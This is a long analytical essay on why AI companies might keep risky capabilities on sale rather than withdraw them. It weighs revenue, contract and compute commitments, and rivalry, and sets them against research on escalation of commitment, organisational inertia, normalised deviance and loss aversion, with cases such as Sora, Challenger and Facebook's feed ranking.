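Many customers have built their own products on AI models. Almost 12,000 organisations each pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, over ten times as many as a year before, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A company whose software depends on one model has to rewrite prompts and repeat tests before it can use another. It will probably wait out a pause of a few days. If the pause lasts long enough that it moves to a competitor, the same work discourages it from coming back. The AI provider's losses therefore rise sharply at some point during a pause, and its managers may not know when.

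A pause also cuts revenue sooner when customers pay by use, because they stop paying the moment the capability stops, whereas a subscriber may pay to the end of the month. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Qualifying customers as a group also spent about nine times as much in the latest quarter as a year before, so a firm that loses a customer may lose years of growth as well as current sales. But a company that uses AI for important decisions wants a supplier it can trust, so a firm that leaves a known fault in place can lose customers too.

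Contracts add to the cost of withdrawal, because a firm may owe its customers credits or refunds if its service falls below the level it promised. It may also sell through other companies. According to Mint's *Explained*, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a withdrawal would interrupt those companies' business with their own customers. A firm's contracts are a weaker excuse if it has had years to add the emergency exception that O'Brien and colleagues suggest and has not done so.

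Lawyers may warn that withdrawing a product looks like admitting that it was defective. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence partly removes this worry. A plaintiff cannot use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, but may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the firm denies it. The rule does not stop regulators, customers or journalists from drawing their own conclusions. It also does not protect a firm that keeps selling after learning of a danger, since that knowledge can support a claim for punitive damages. A legal estimate has to include both the risk of withdrawing and the risk of continuing to sell, and it may well favour withdrawal.

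### Computing bills that continue after a withdrawal

Anthropic's prospectus shows in unusual detail what an AI firm must pay regardless of its sales. The October version left the total blank, but an amendment of 2 November put contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Observer reports that the amendment of 10 November put purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Almost all of this is for computing and infrastructure. The largest agreements with stated amounts and terms appear below, taken from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which lists them from the October filing.

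| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract and does not put it right |
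| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract and does not put it right, or for capacity it has not delivered |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum payments. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes a September draft in which Anthropic wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." According to the draft, Anthropic would spend $518 billion or more with six partners, and about 80% of that was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use.

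A calculating manager ignores costs that stay the same whatever the firm decides, so these commitments alone are no reason to keep a particular capability. But they do reduce what the firm saves by withdrawing it. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion. At that ratio, withdrawing a capability that earned $100 million would save only about $15 million in serving costs, and less if Anthropic had to pay for the chips anyway.

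The weak point in this argument is that the chips have other uses. Anthropic runs its computing capacity as one pool for research, training and customers, and says demand exceeds supply. Under those conditions, chips that one capability no longer needs can serve other customers the next day, which reduces the loss from withdrawal. Fixed bills make withdrawal expensive mainly when a firm has idle chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, which would leave the company struggling to meet its commitments. If that happened, the company would face more pressure to keep every capability that brings in revenue.

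Anthropic could have afforded to stop for a week. Its revenue in the September quarter was about $17 billion, or roughly $1.3 billion a week. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures set out by the blog thezvi. A week without revenue would have used up about 1% of that, and withdrawing a single capability would have cost less. A long withdrawal of its main model would be harder to afford, because Anthropic's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover what it has promised to spend.

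### Waiting for rivals to move

A firm that withdraws a capability alone may hand its customers to a competitor that sells something equally dangerous. The firm then bears the full cost of withdrawing, while the public gets little benefit. The concern is realistic in a market with few sellers. Observer reports an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of enterprise spending on direct access to language models. For many customers of one, the other is therefore the obvious substitute.

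Suppose two firms sell the same risky capability and each must decide whether to withdraw it. The numbers are one firm's payoffs for each combination of decisions, and the other firm faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival withdraws | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Firm withdraws | 8 | 0 |
| Firm keeps | 7 | 5 |

If both firms withdraw the capability, each does well because customers wait and neither faces an accident or the lawsuits that follow. If only one withdraws, it loses its customers and gets nothing. The other gains customers but takes all the blame when something goes wrong, so it ends up slightly worse off than if both had withdrawn. Each firm therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

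Both firms may keep the capability even though they would be better off if both withdrew it. With these numbers, a firm should withdraw only if it thinks there is more than a five in six chance that its rival will too. A private belief that the rival is probably sensible doesn't meet that threshold, but a public commitment, or an outside evaluator that both firms trust, might make each firm confident enough to withdraw.

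The outcome depends on how much a firm gains from being the only seller. If being the only seller were worth 12 instead of 7, each firm would keep selling whatever its rival did, and promises to each other would not help unless someone could enforce them. Managers who tell the public "we would stop if the others did" are claiming that their firm faces the lower payoff, but it might face the higher one.

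AI firms have used this reasoning about development. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow its frontier work alone and wants the whole industry to slow together. Anthropic also changed its safety policy in 2026 so that its willingness to pause depends on its lead over competitors. Neither position covers products already on sale, where a firm has existing customers to lose and may have a stronger case for waiting until competitors act too.

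### Do firms withdraw when it pays?

If firms keep capabilities because of a business calculation, they should also withdraw them promptly once withdrawal becomes profitable. Routine retirements fit this prediction. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In April 2025 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would switch off GPT-4.5 Preview, explaining that the newer GPT-4.1 matched or beat it on many tasks at much lower cost. Google retired the last stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, a year after releasing it.

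Retirements like these cost a firm little. Most customers move to a newer model from the same seller, although the protests over GPT-4o showed that some object, and the firm can use the old model's chips for other work. These retirements show that AI firms can withdraw models from paying customers on a fixed date. However, they are poor evidence against the psychological explanation, because executives who expect to keep the revenue have no loss to avoid.

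The closure of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a harder test because OpenAI offered no equivalent product in its place. OpenAI launched the app in September 2025, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January downloads had fallen by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the cost at about $1 million a day and reports that the number of users fell from about a million to 500,000. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app and the service through which developers used the model. The decision also ended Disney's agreement to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

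OpenAI was short of computing power, and it moved what Sora had been using to coding and business products. Sora was losing users and its chips had become worth more elsewhere, so the decision fits the business explanation. OpenAI gave up a famous product after six months, even though its executives had praised it extravagantly, so neither attachment to the product nor a preference for the status quo was enough to prevent its withdrawal.

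The notice periods also fit this view. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app closed on 26 April, about a month after the announcement, but OpenAI scheduled the developer service to end on 24 September, six months after the announcement. Developers with products to rebuild got more time than people who made videos for fun. OpenAI also kept its Sora researchers and moved them to simulating the physical world for robotics, which may have made it cheaper to bring Sora back. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported a plan to do so, as one would expect of a firm that had kept the option to return.

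Sora is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities. AP (2026) reported that the app had raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere since its launch, yet OpenAI kept it running. Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, also drawing on the Wall Street Journal, attributes the closure to the need for computing power, not to liability for copyright infringement. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported criticism from civil society groups that people harmed by Sora were left without redress. A firm that compares only its own costs and revenues would likewise keep a product running while other people bore the losses, and close it when its own losses grew too large. But we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if a very profitable product had caused the same harm.

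### Telling calculation from bias

Managers can produce business reasons after they have made up their minds. In the worked example, keeping the feature is the better choice only if a relaunch would cost more than 20. A manager who wants to keep it for other reasons can estimate the cost at 40, and hardly anyone outside the firm could dispute the figure. Estimates of competitors' intentions, customers' patience and future demand are just as easy to adjust. If keeping any product counts as a sound investment in an uncertain future, no evidence could show that the business explanation is wrong.

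Records made before the decision would be the best evidence that a firm was calculating. They should include estimates of the revenue at risk, the cost of returning to the market and the chance of a fix, along with the figures at which the firm would change its mind. Outsiders could later compare the estimates with what happened. If a firm predicts that it will lose 20% of its customers during a two-week pause, and only 2% leave, its next prediction deserves less trust. One wrong estimate proves little, but repeated errors that all favour keeping the product would suggest bias or self-interest.

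Behaviour can be informative even without documents. A calculating firm should become more willing to withdraw a capability when a long contract expires, when its chips are in short supply or when a competitor withdraws first. Whether a feature's revenue was already counted in this year's forecast should not affect the firm's decision, because the money is the same either way, but it should matter a great deal to executives who judge losses from a reference point. It would therefore be useful to compare two features with equal prospects, one of which earned more than the firm had forecast. If the psychological explanation is right, executives should give up the unexpected revenue more easily.

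The reasons managers give sometimes suggest that they are not making a business calculation. An executive may argue for keeping a model because the firm spent a billion dollars training it, but that money is gone whether or not the firm withdraws the model. An executive who cites next year's computing bill without asking whether the chips could do other work makes a similar mistake. Refusing a cheap correction is also hard to defend as calculation. A firm that looked only at its profits would block one kind of request if doing so cost almost nothing and protected it from a likely lawsuit.

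## The third view: the resistance lies in how organisations work

A firm may turn down a cheap correction even though most of its staff would approve it if asked in private. The organisational explanation is that nobody makes the whole decision. A product manager has a revenue target, the safety team can advise but cannot give orders, and the chief executive reads a one-page summary. The capability can stay on sale even when all of them do their jobs properly.

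In one role-play, people's assigned jobs seemed to affect their decisions more than their morals did. Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, had 57 groups act as the board of a company that sold a dangerous drug, and none of them withdrew it. When other people judged that choice in a questionnaire, 97% called it irresponsible. The comparison isn't exact, because the players knew that no real patient was at risk. But it is unlikely that most of them would have approved of the decision if they had only read about it.

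### Escalation of commitment

People can become attached to a course of action because they chose it, and put more into it as it fails. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this on 240 business students, who played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research. The rest read that another executive had already chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either badly or well. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division chosen in the first round.

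| | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| Student chose it | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| Another executive chose it | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

When the division had done badly, people who had chosen it themselves gave it about $3.6 million more than people who had not, but the difference was less than $1 million when it had done well. Staw attributes this to self-justification. If the second investment succeeds, the first no longer looks like a mistake. An executive who approved an AI feature might likewise pay for one repair after another, because removing the feature would mean admitting that the launch was wrong.

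Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which Staw's students had given the most money, and saw no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran all four conditions with 365 Polish speakers, who gave more money to successful divisions whether or not they had chosen them. Their study omitted the step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice. Executives often have to argue for a launch in writing, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw's result.

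Staw's result may also have a simpler cause. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that people who choose an option usually prefer it, whereas some who inherit someone else's choice would have chosen differently. If they are right, a new executive who likes the product will hold on to it as firmly as the one who launched it.

Money already spent can have a similar effect. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students whether an airline should spend $1 million on a plane that radar cannot detect, although a competitor already sold a better one. When the airline had spent nothing, 10 out of 60 said yes. When the money was the last tenth of the project's budget, 41 out of 48 said yes. In a follow-up, students who had read about the earlier spending put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among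 students who had not. Earlier spending may therefore distort the forecasts that a calculating manager relies on.

The effect wore off with real customers. Arkes and Blumer gave randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price used about 4.1 tickets and the others about 3.3, but there was no significant difference in the second half. In an experiment with real money, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that the more people had invested at the start, the less likely they were to continue, although the usual bias appeared in hypothetical scenarios.

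Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled several decades of results and found more escalation when people had sunk costs and when they were responsible for the original decision. *The psychology of project termination*, which draws on their review, lists sunk costs, self-justification and closeness to completion as the causes researchers have studied most. These causes mostly concern one person's thinking about an unfinished project, so they explain less about how a company keeps a finished product on sale.

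*Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (Guler, 2007) examined American venture capital firms, which invest in young companies in rounds and can stop after any of them. The more rounds a firm had funded, the less likely it was to stop, and better prospects did not explain the pattern. Guler's interviews pointed to politics among the partners and to relations with other investors. For example, a partner who votes to drop a colleague's company may need that colleague's vote later.

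*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) examines mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises after the two companies sign, the purchase costs more for reasons unrelated to the business being bought. Buyers who had paid more by chance were slower to sell the business later. The rate of sale was 8% to 9% lower at the upper quartile of these chance costs than at the lower quartile. Companies therefore seem to act on sunk costs, but an effect of this size would rarely keep a plainly dangerous product on the market.

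Persistence can also help a manager's reputation. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 people, which found that people put more trust in decision-makers who escalate their commitment to a course of action. A manager who has promised customers a dependable AI product may therefore lose standing by withdrawing it, even if she privately thinks the evidence justifies doing so.

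### Targets that rise with success

Cyert and March (1963), in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, argued that companies look for a satisfactory result rather than the best possible one. They called the satisfactory level the aspiration level. A company updates it by combining its old target with its own latest result and the results of comparable companies:

- new target = a × old target + b × own result + c × peers' result

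The weights a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that a company's result, its target and its peers' results all start at 100. The company launches an AI feature that raises its result to 120. Its target rises to 106 after one year and 109 after two, and approaches 112 if nothing else changes. Withdrawing the feature in the first year would leave the company level with its target, but withdrawing it after two years would leave it 9 short. If its peers launch similar features and also reach 120, the target will in time rise to 120.

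An aspiration level resembles the reference point in prospect theory, but organisations write it into budgets and bonus plans. An executive who feels no attachment to the revenue still has to meet the target, and so does her successor. Because the target takes time to rise, resistance should grow over a product's first few years.

Cyert and March also observed that companies seldom weigh all their goals against one another. Each department has its own goals, and the company deals with conflicts between them one at a time. A product team can therefore reject a safety measure because it would reduce the team's growth figure, without anyone working out whether the measure would benefit the company as a whole. This could explain why a firm refuses a correction that would pay for itself.

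Managers who miss a target may become bold or cautious depending on what they focus on. In *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention*, March and Shapira (1992) modelled managers who attend either to their target or to the point at which the firm would fail. In the model, managers who are below target and focused on it take larger risks to reach it, while those focused on survival become more careful as failure gets closer. A firm about to miss its sales target might therefore keep a risky feature, then withdraw it once lawyers warn of bankruptcy, even though the feature is no more dangerous than before. Researchers have since used company data to test how targets affect risk-taking, with mixed results.

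### Routines and threats

Hannan and Freeman (1984) argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* that the routines that help organisations survive can also make them hard to change. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did, and organisations achieve this by repeating the same routines. The survivors are therefore slow to change, especially in their core features (mission, authority structure, technology and market strategy). Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to increase with age and size.

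AI companies release new models every few months and retire old ones on schedule, but they can still be slow to remove one in an emergency. Launches follow a checklist and a schedule, and staff have done them before. If nobody has practised an emergency withdrawal, staff must find out which customers depend on the model and who may switch it off, while executives are still arguing about whether to withdraw it. This kind of inertia should affect sudden withdrawals much more than planned retirements.

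A sense of threat may push people further towards what they know. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations, and proposed that a threatened organisation takes in less information, concentrates control at the top and falls back on familiar responses. This works well when the threat is familiar. But a company that has handled many service outages might treat a new kind of model failure as another outage, and rush to restore the service when it should keep the model offline.

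This prediction is in tension with Cyert and March's, since they expected a company that misses its target to start looking for new solutions. March and Shapira's distinction could reconcile the two, because a company can miss a target without fearing for its survival. But the distinction only helps if researchers establish in advance whether managers are focused on the target or on survival. Otherwise, researchers can use it to explain either boldness or rigidity after the fact.

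### How a warning becomes routine

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found damage to a seal in 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight. They studied it, judged that the joint still had a sufficient safety margin, and let the flights continue. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

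In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) called this gradual change the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed the rules and that years of small, documented judgements had made the damage seem normal. Her account conflicts with the business explanation because, on her reading, nobody knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew's lives.

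Warnings also became weaker as they moved up, with each level of review receiving a shorter version of the engineers' analysis. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Managers at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers then overruled them. The NASA officials with final authority over the launch did not hear of the dispute.

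Something similar could happen at an AI company without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an engineer writes that her tests cannot rule out that a model helps people make a toxin. Her manager reports that the tests found no clear evidence of such help, and a vice president tells the board that the model passed its safety tests. Each summary is defensible given the one before it, but the board never learns that the question is still open.

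Challenger is a single case that Vaughan studied knowing how it ended. Anyone who starts from a disaster will find warnings that people explained away, and will miss the many harmless oddities that engineers rightly accepted. At an AI company, the warning sign is a limit that the company relaxes without new evidence, such as raising a filter's permitted failure rate from 1% to 2% only because nobody has yet reported harm.

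### Facebook's ranking formula

Facebook's news feed uses machine learning to predict how each user will react to a post, and ranks posts by those predictions. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later disclosed internal documents about the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) drew on them in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. They reported that the formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment.

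Ignoring further adjustments, a post with a 30% chance of getting a like from a user scored 0.3. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a significant comment scored 0.7 and ranked higher. People often comment because they are angry. Facebook's data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that the change had led them to use more negative messages.

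Staff proposed several corrections, none of which would have shut down the feed. One was to remove the extra weight given to posts that the system expected to be reshared through long chains of people. Facebook did this for health and civic posts. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing this but did not want to apply it broadly. The company would not launch it, she wrote, "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", referring to the internal measure of meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

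Facebook's angry-face emoji had a similar history. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that Facebook at first counted the emoji as five likes, then reduced its weight in steps, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

Facebook rejected the Journal's account. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any ranking system, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. Nick Clegg, who ran its public affairs, accused the newspaper of mischaracterising the company's work and motives. Lever's point is a fair answer to anyone who blames the formula for political division in general, but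 it does not show whether Stepanov's proposal would have reduced the spread of false posts.

The condition placed on that proposal fits Cyert and March's theory closely. Facebook had presented meaningful interactions as a way to improve users' wellbeing, and the measure then became a constraint on any remedy. Calculation could also explain the condition, because people who interact more come back more often and see more advertising. The emoji example is somewhat weaker support for that explanation, since removing the emoji's weight did not reduce activity. Managers could not have been sure of that beforehand, but a company that routinely tests changes on a small share of its users could easily have found out.

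The case gives less support to the idea that organisations keep capabilities their leaders would drop. The warning reached the chief executive, who controlled a majority of shareholder votes, and he made the decision. He had also announced the ranking change himself, as escalation of commitment would require, but the published documents do not show that this influenced him.

### Predictions that could prove the view wrong

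Much of the evidence on escalation comes from students making decisions for invented companies, with no money or career at stake. Some researchers have recruited people with relevant jobs. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, for instance, ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that persisting with a failing project affects later decisions differently from abandoning a promising one. But managers who answer questions about an imaginary product still don't have to face colleagues afterwards.

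Inertia has a different weakness as an explanation, because it is circular to infer inertia from a company's slowness and then use it to explain that slowness. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the supposed cause separately. For instance, they could count how many departments must approve a withdrawal before finding out how long the withdrawal takes. If companies that require many approvals withdrew products as quickly as companies that require few, that part of the explanation would be wrong.

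A change of manager can also help show which mechanism is at work. If the firm decides by calculation, a new manager who sees the same forecasts should make the same decision. If self-justification is holding the firm back, the new manager should withdraw the capability sooner, because she has no launch to defend. Consistent with this, Guenzel found the effect of sunk costs mainly while the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office. But if the cause is a sales target or a cumbersome approval process, a new manager should make little difference, since she takes over both. A failure to speed up withdrawal would therefore not refute the organisational explanation as a whole.

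To test whether summaries are the problem, a company could send its engineers' original findings on some products directly to the board, and the usual summaries on others. If directors acted no faster on the original findings, softened news would not be the cause of the delay.

The most direct test would be to show all the executives who take part in the decision the same evidence and forecasts, then have them vote in secret before they meet. If they are biased or have calculated that the product should stay, most will vote to keep it. If most vote to withdraw it and the company keeps it anyway, the cause must lie in what happens between the vote and the decision.

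## Whether findings about individuals hold for firms

Most of the evidence for loss aversion and status quo bias comes from students who decided alone. The executives of an AI company have years of experience, decide in meetings and mostly risk other people's money. These differences may weaken the biases, strengthen them or leave them unchanged.

Whether prospect theory applies to a firm depends partly on whether the people who decide share a reference point. A sales director may judge a withdrawal against this quarter's target, a safety lead against a year without incidents, and a chief executive against a competitor's growth. The sales director would then see the withdrawal as a loss, while the safety lead might see it as a gain. Researchers therefore cannot use prospect theory to predict the firm's decision until they know whose reference point will determine it.

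For loss aversion to affect a firm's decisions, someone must also feel the loss or be penalised for it. Executives don't own most of the revenue they would give up, so they might not mind losing it unless their bonuses or their standing with investors depend on it. *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior* (Genesove and Mayer, 2001) cites Benartzi and Thaler's argument that loss aversion should affect professional fund managers because it affects the people who judge their results.

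The habit must also persist in firms despite pressures that could correct it. Executives may learn from experience to ignore what they used to have, colleagues may point out the mistake, and competitors may take business from companies that make it. Competition is probably a weak check while two companies receive most of the enterprise spending on language models, so most of the correction would have to come from experience and colleagues.

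### Practice in giving things up

In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List tested the effect of trading experience at sports-card shows, where professional dealers and ordinary collectors trade memorabilia. He gave each of 148 people one of two collectors' items at random and offered to exchange it for the other. About half should have accepted, because each person had an even chance of getting the item they liked less. About 45% of the dealers accepted, compared with about 23% of the other visitors.

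List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, ran a similar test with more than 375 people, using mugs and chocolate bars, which card dealers do not trade professionally. Inexperienced visitors behaved much as prospect theory predicts, while experienced traders behaved largely as standard economics predicts. Ordinary collectors had to make about eleven or more trades a month before the effect weakened. List concluded that people learn mainly as sellers, becoming more willing to part with what they have.

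People who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers. List therefore arranged for some participants to gain trading experience, and reported in a second article, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011), that experience alone can remove the anomaly.

Few executives have had this kind of practice with withdrawals. A card dealer trades cards many times a month and soon learns whether each deal was good. An AI executive may take part in dozens of launches and routine retirements but only one or two emergency withdrawals, and may never find out what would have happened if the product had stayed in use. List's results suggest that executives should be fairly detached about retiring an old model, but it is much less clear how they will behave in an emergency.

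### Futures traders and students

Experience did not help in a related experiment. *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2002) compared 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, including brokers, clerks and exchange staff, with 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units of money and chose how much to bet. Each bet had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the amount staked, and otherwise the stake was lost. Some participants saw the result after every round. The others fixed their bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

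Each unit bet earns a sixth of a unit on average, so someone who cared only about the average would bet everything, however often they saw the results. People who dislike losses do care how often they see results, because a bettor loses a single round two times in three but loses money over three rounds only by losing all of them, which happens about 30% of the time. By Haigh and List's calculation, a person will refuse single rounds if losses weigh more than 1.25 times as much as gains, but will accept a set of three if losses weigh up to 1.56 times as much. The formula is rough, since at the average loss-aversion estimate of about 2 it predicts that nobody will bet.

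| Average bet out of 100 | Result after every round | Result after every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 51 | 63 |
| Traders | 45 | 75 |

The traders were more sensitive than the students to how often they saw results, although Haigh and List had expected them to be less so. The traders showed the same pattern when they later bet their winnings, staking about 60% when they saw results rarely and under 40% when they saw them often. *Myopic Loss Aversion*, a summary of another experiment, reports that professional traders also show the bias in a natural field setting.

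Haigh and List suggest that people may think about gambles differently from swaps that involve no risk, which would explain why practice helped the card dealers and not the futures traders. A withdrawal resembles both, because an executive gives up known revenue to avoid an uncertain harm. How often executives look at the figures could also matter. A company that checks its revenue daily will quickly see the revenue lost to a pause, but an accident that the pause prevented will never appear in those figures. This is only a guess, because the traders were deciding whether to take on a new gamble and had no existing product to give up.

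### Property owners facing a loss

Genesove and Mayer studied real sales with large sums at stake, using 5,792 listings of flats in downtown Boston between 1990 and 1997. Prices had fallen by more than 40% in the four years after 1989, and about 55% of sellers could expect to get less than they had paid. Sellers facing a loss asked for more than other sellers did, by 25% to 35% of the expected loss, even though what a seller once paid has no bearing on what a flat is worth today. A seller who stood to lose $40,000 would ask roughly $10,000 to $14,000 more than a neighbour who had bought a similar flat cheaply.

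Investors, who owned about 40% of the flats, are a better guide to companies than owner-occupiers because they hold property for money. Owner-occupiers raised their asking price by 50% of the expected loss and investors by 24%. When Genesove and Mayer adjusted for unrecorded differences in quality, the figures fell to 42% and 16%, and the investors' figure was no longer statistically significant. But the two groups reacted in much the same way to small losses and differed mainly over large ones. Holding an asset for money seems to weaken the effect but does not clearly eliminate it. An executive may therefore treat an AI feature partly as an asset to trade and partly as a possession they are reluctant to give up.

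The market only partly corrected these sellers' behaviour. Those who found a buyer sold for more than comparable sellers did, by 3% to 18% of the expected loss, although the 3% estimate is not distinguishable from zero. They also waited longer for a sale, and the owners most sensitive to losses tended to take their flats off the market.

A comment on the article, also called *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior*, argues that loss aversion cannot explain the sellers' reluctance. For single-family houses, the estimated effect also shrinks considerably once researchers allow for the neighbourhood and the size of the mortgage. Owners who face losses may own different kinds of homes from owners who do not.

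Research on companies could copy the way Genesove and Mayer chose their reference point. Nearly a fifth of the sellers had lost money only after adjusting for inflation. Asking prices responded to losses in unadjusted dollars and hardly at all to inflation-adjusted losses, which was evidence that sellers compared prices with the dollar amount they had paid. A researcher with access to an AI company's records could check whether executives react to shortfalls from last year's revenue or from this year's forecast, instead of assuming one of them.

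### Decisions by committee

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, looked for experiments that compared the biases of individuals and groups. They found fewer than 30, covering 15 biases, seven of which had only one study each. The most common result was that groups were more biased than individuals, but there was no general pattern. The results on framing, which includes whether people see an outcome as a gain or a loss, conflicted.

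Kerr and colleagues argue that there can be no simple answer. They used a model by the psychologist James Davis, which links members' initial preferences to the group's decision through a rule such as majority vote. A majority vote exaggerates whatever most members already prefer, so its effect on a bias depends on how divided the members initially were.

Majority voting should make status quo bias worse in a company whose executives are divided and milder in one where they largely agree. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equation implies that if 45% of executives would choose a product as a new option, about 54% would keep it as the status quo. If committees of five, drawn at random from these executives, decide by majority, the share choosing the product rises from about 41% to 57%, so voting nearly doubles the effect of the bias. If only 10% of executives would choose the product as a new option,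 about 25% would keep it as the status quo. The committee share then rises only from about 1% to 10%, so voting reduces the effect.

Suppose that 60% of people mistakenly let money already spent influence their decisions. Groups of five that decided by majority vote would make this mistake 68% of the time. If any member who saw the mistake could convince the rest through discussion, groups would make it only when all five members were prone to it, which would happen 8% of the time. In *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations* (1998), however, both individuals and groups made this mistake, and majorities who were prone to it had more influence than the more rational minorities.

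Whyte (1993), in *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, gave individuals and groups six investment scenarios in which substantial money had already gone into a failing course of action. According to Kerr and colleagues, past spending influenced the groups more than the individuals. However, *The Impact of Group Dynamics on Escalating Commitment* (2025), which covers three experiments, reports that people in larger teams felt less psychological commitment. Both results can be right, since someone who feels little attachment to a decision may still go along with the majority.

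Kerr and colleagues analysed only groups whose members all had the same information. The engineers, lawyers and salespeople on a company's committee know different things, so they could correct one another better than the groups in these experiments, if whoever knows an awkward fact is present and speaks up.

### Companies that fall behind

Other researchers have looked for evidence of prospect theory in companies' accounts. Bowman (1980), in *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management*, compared companies within 85 industries. In most of these industries, the companies with more variable profits earned less, although economists generally expect riskier businesses to earn more on average.

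Fiegenbaum and Thomas (1988), in *Attitudes Toward Risk and the Risk-Return Paradox*, treated the typical return in each industry as the reference point for its companies. Among companies below that point, those with lower returns had more variable profits, while among companies above it, those with higher returns did. They concluded that managers take more risks when their companies are behind and become cautious when they are ahead. On this account, an AI company that had fallen behind its competitors would be more likely to keep a risky product on sale.

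Ruefli (1990), in *Mean-Variance Approaches to Risk-Return Relationships in Strategy*, objected that the researchers had calculated both the average return and its variability from the same few years of profits. A relationship found this way may not hold in other years, or even within parts of the same period, so it is poor evidence about managers' attitudes to risk.

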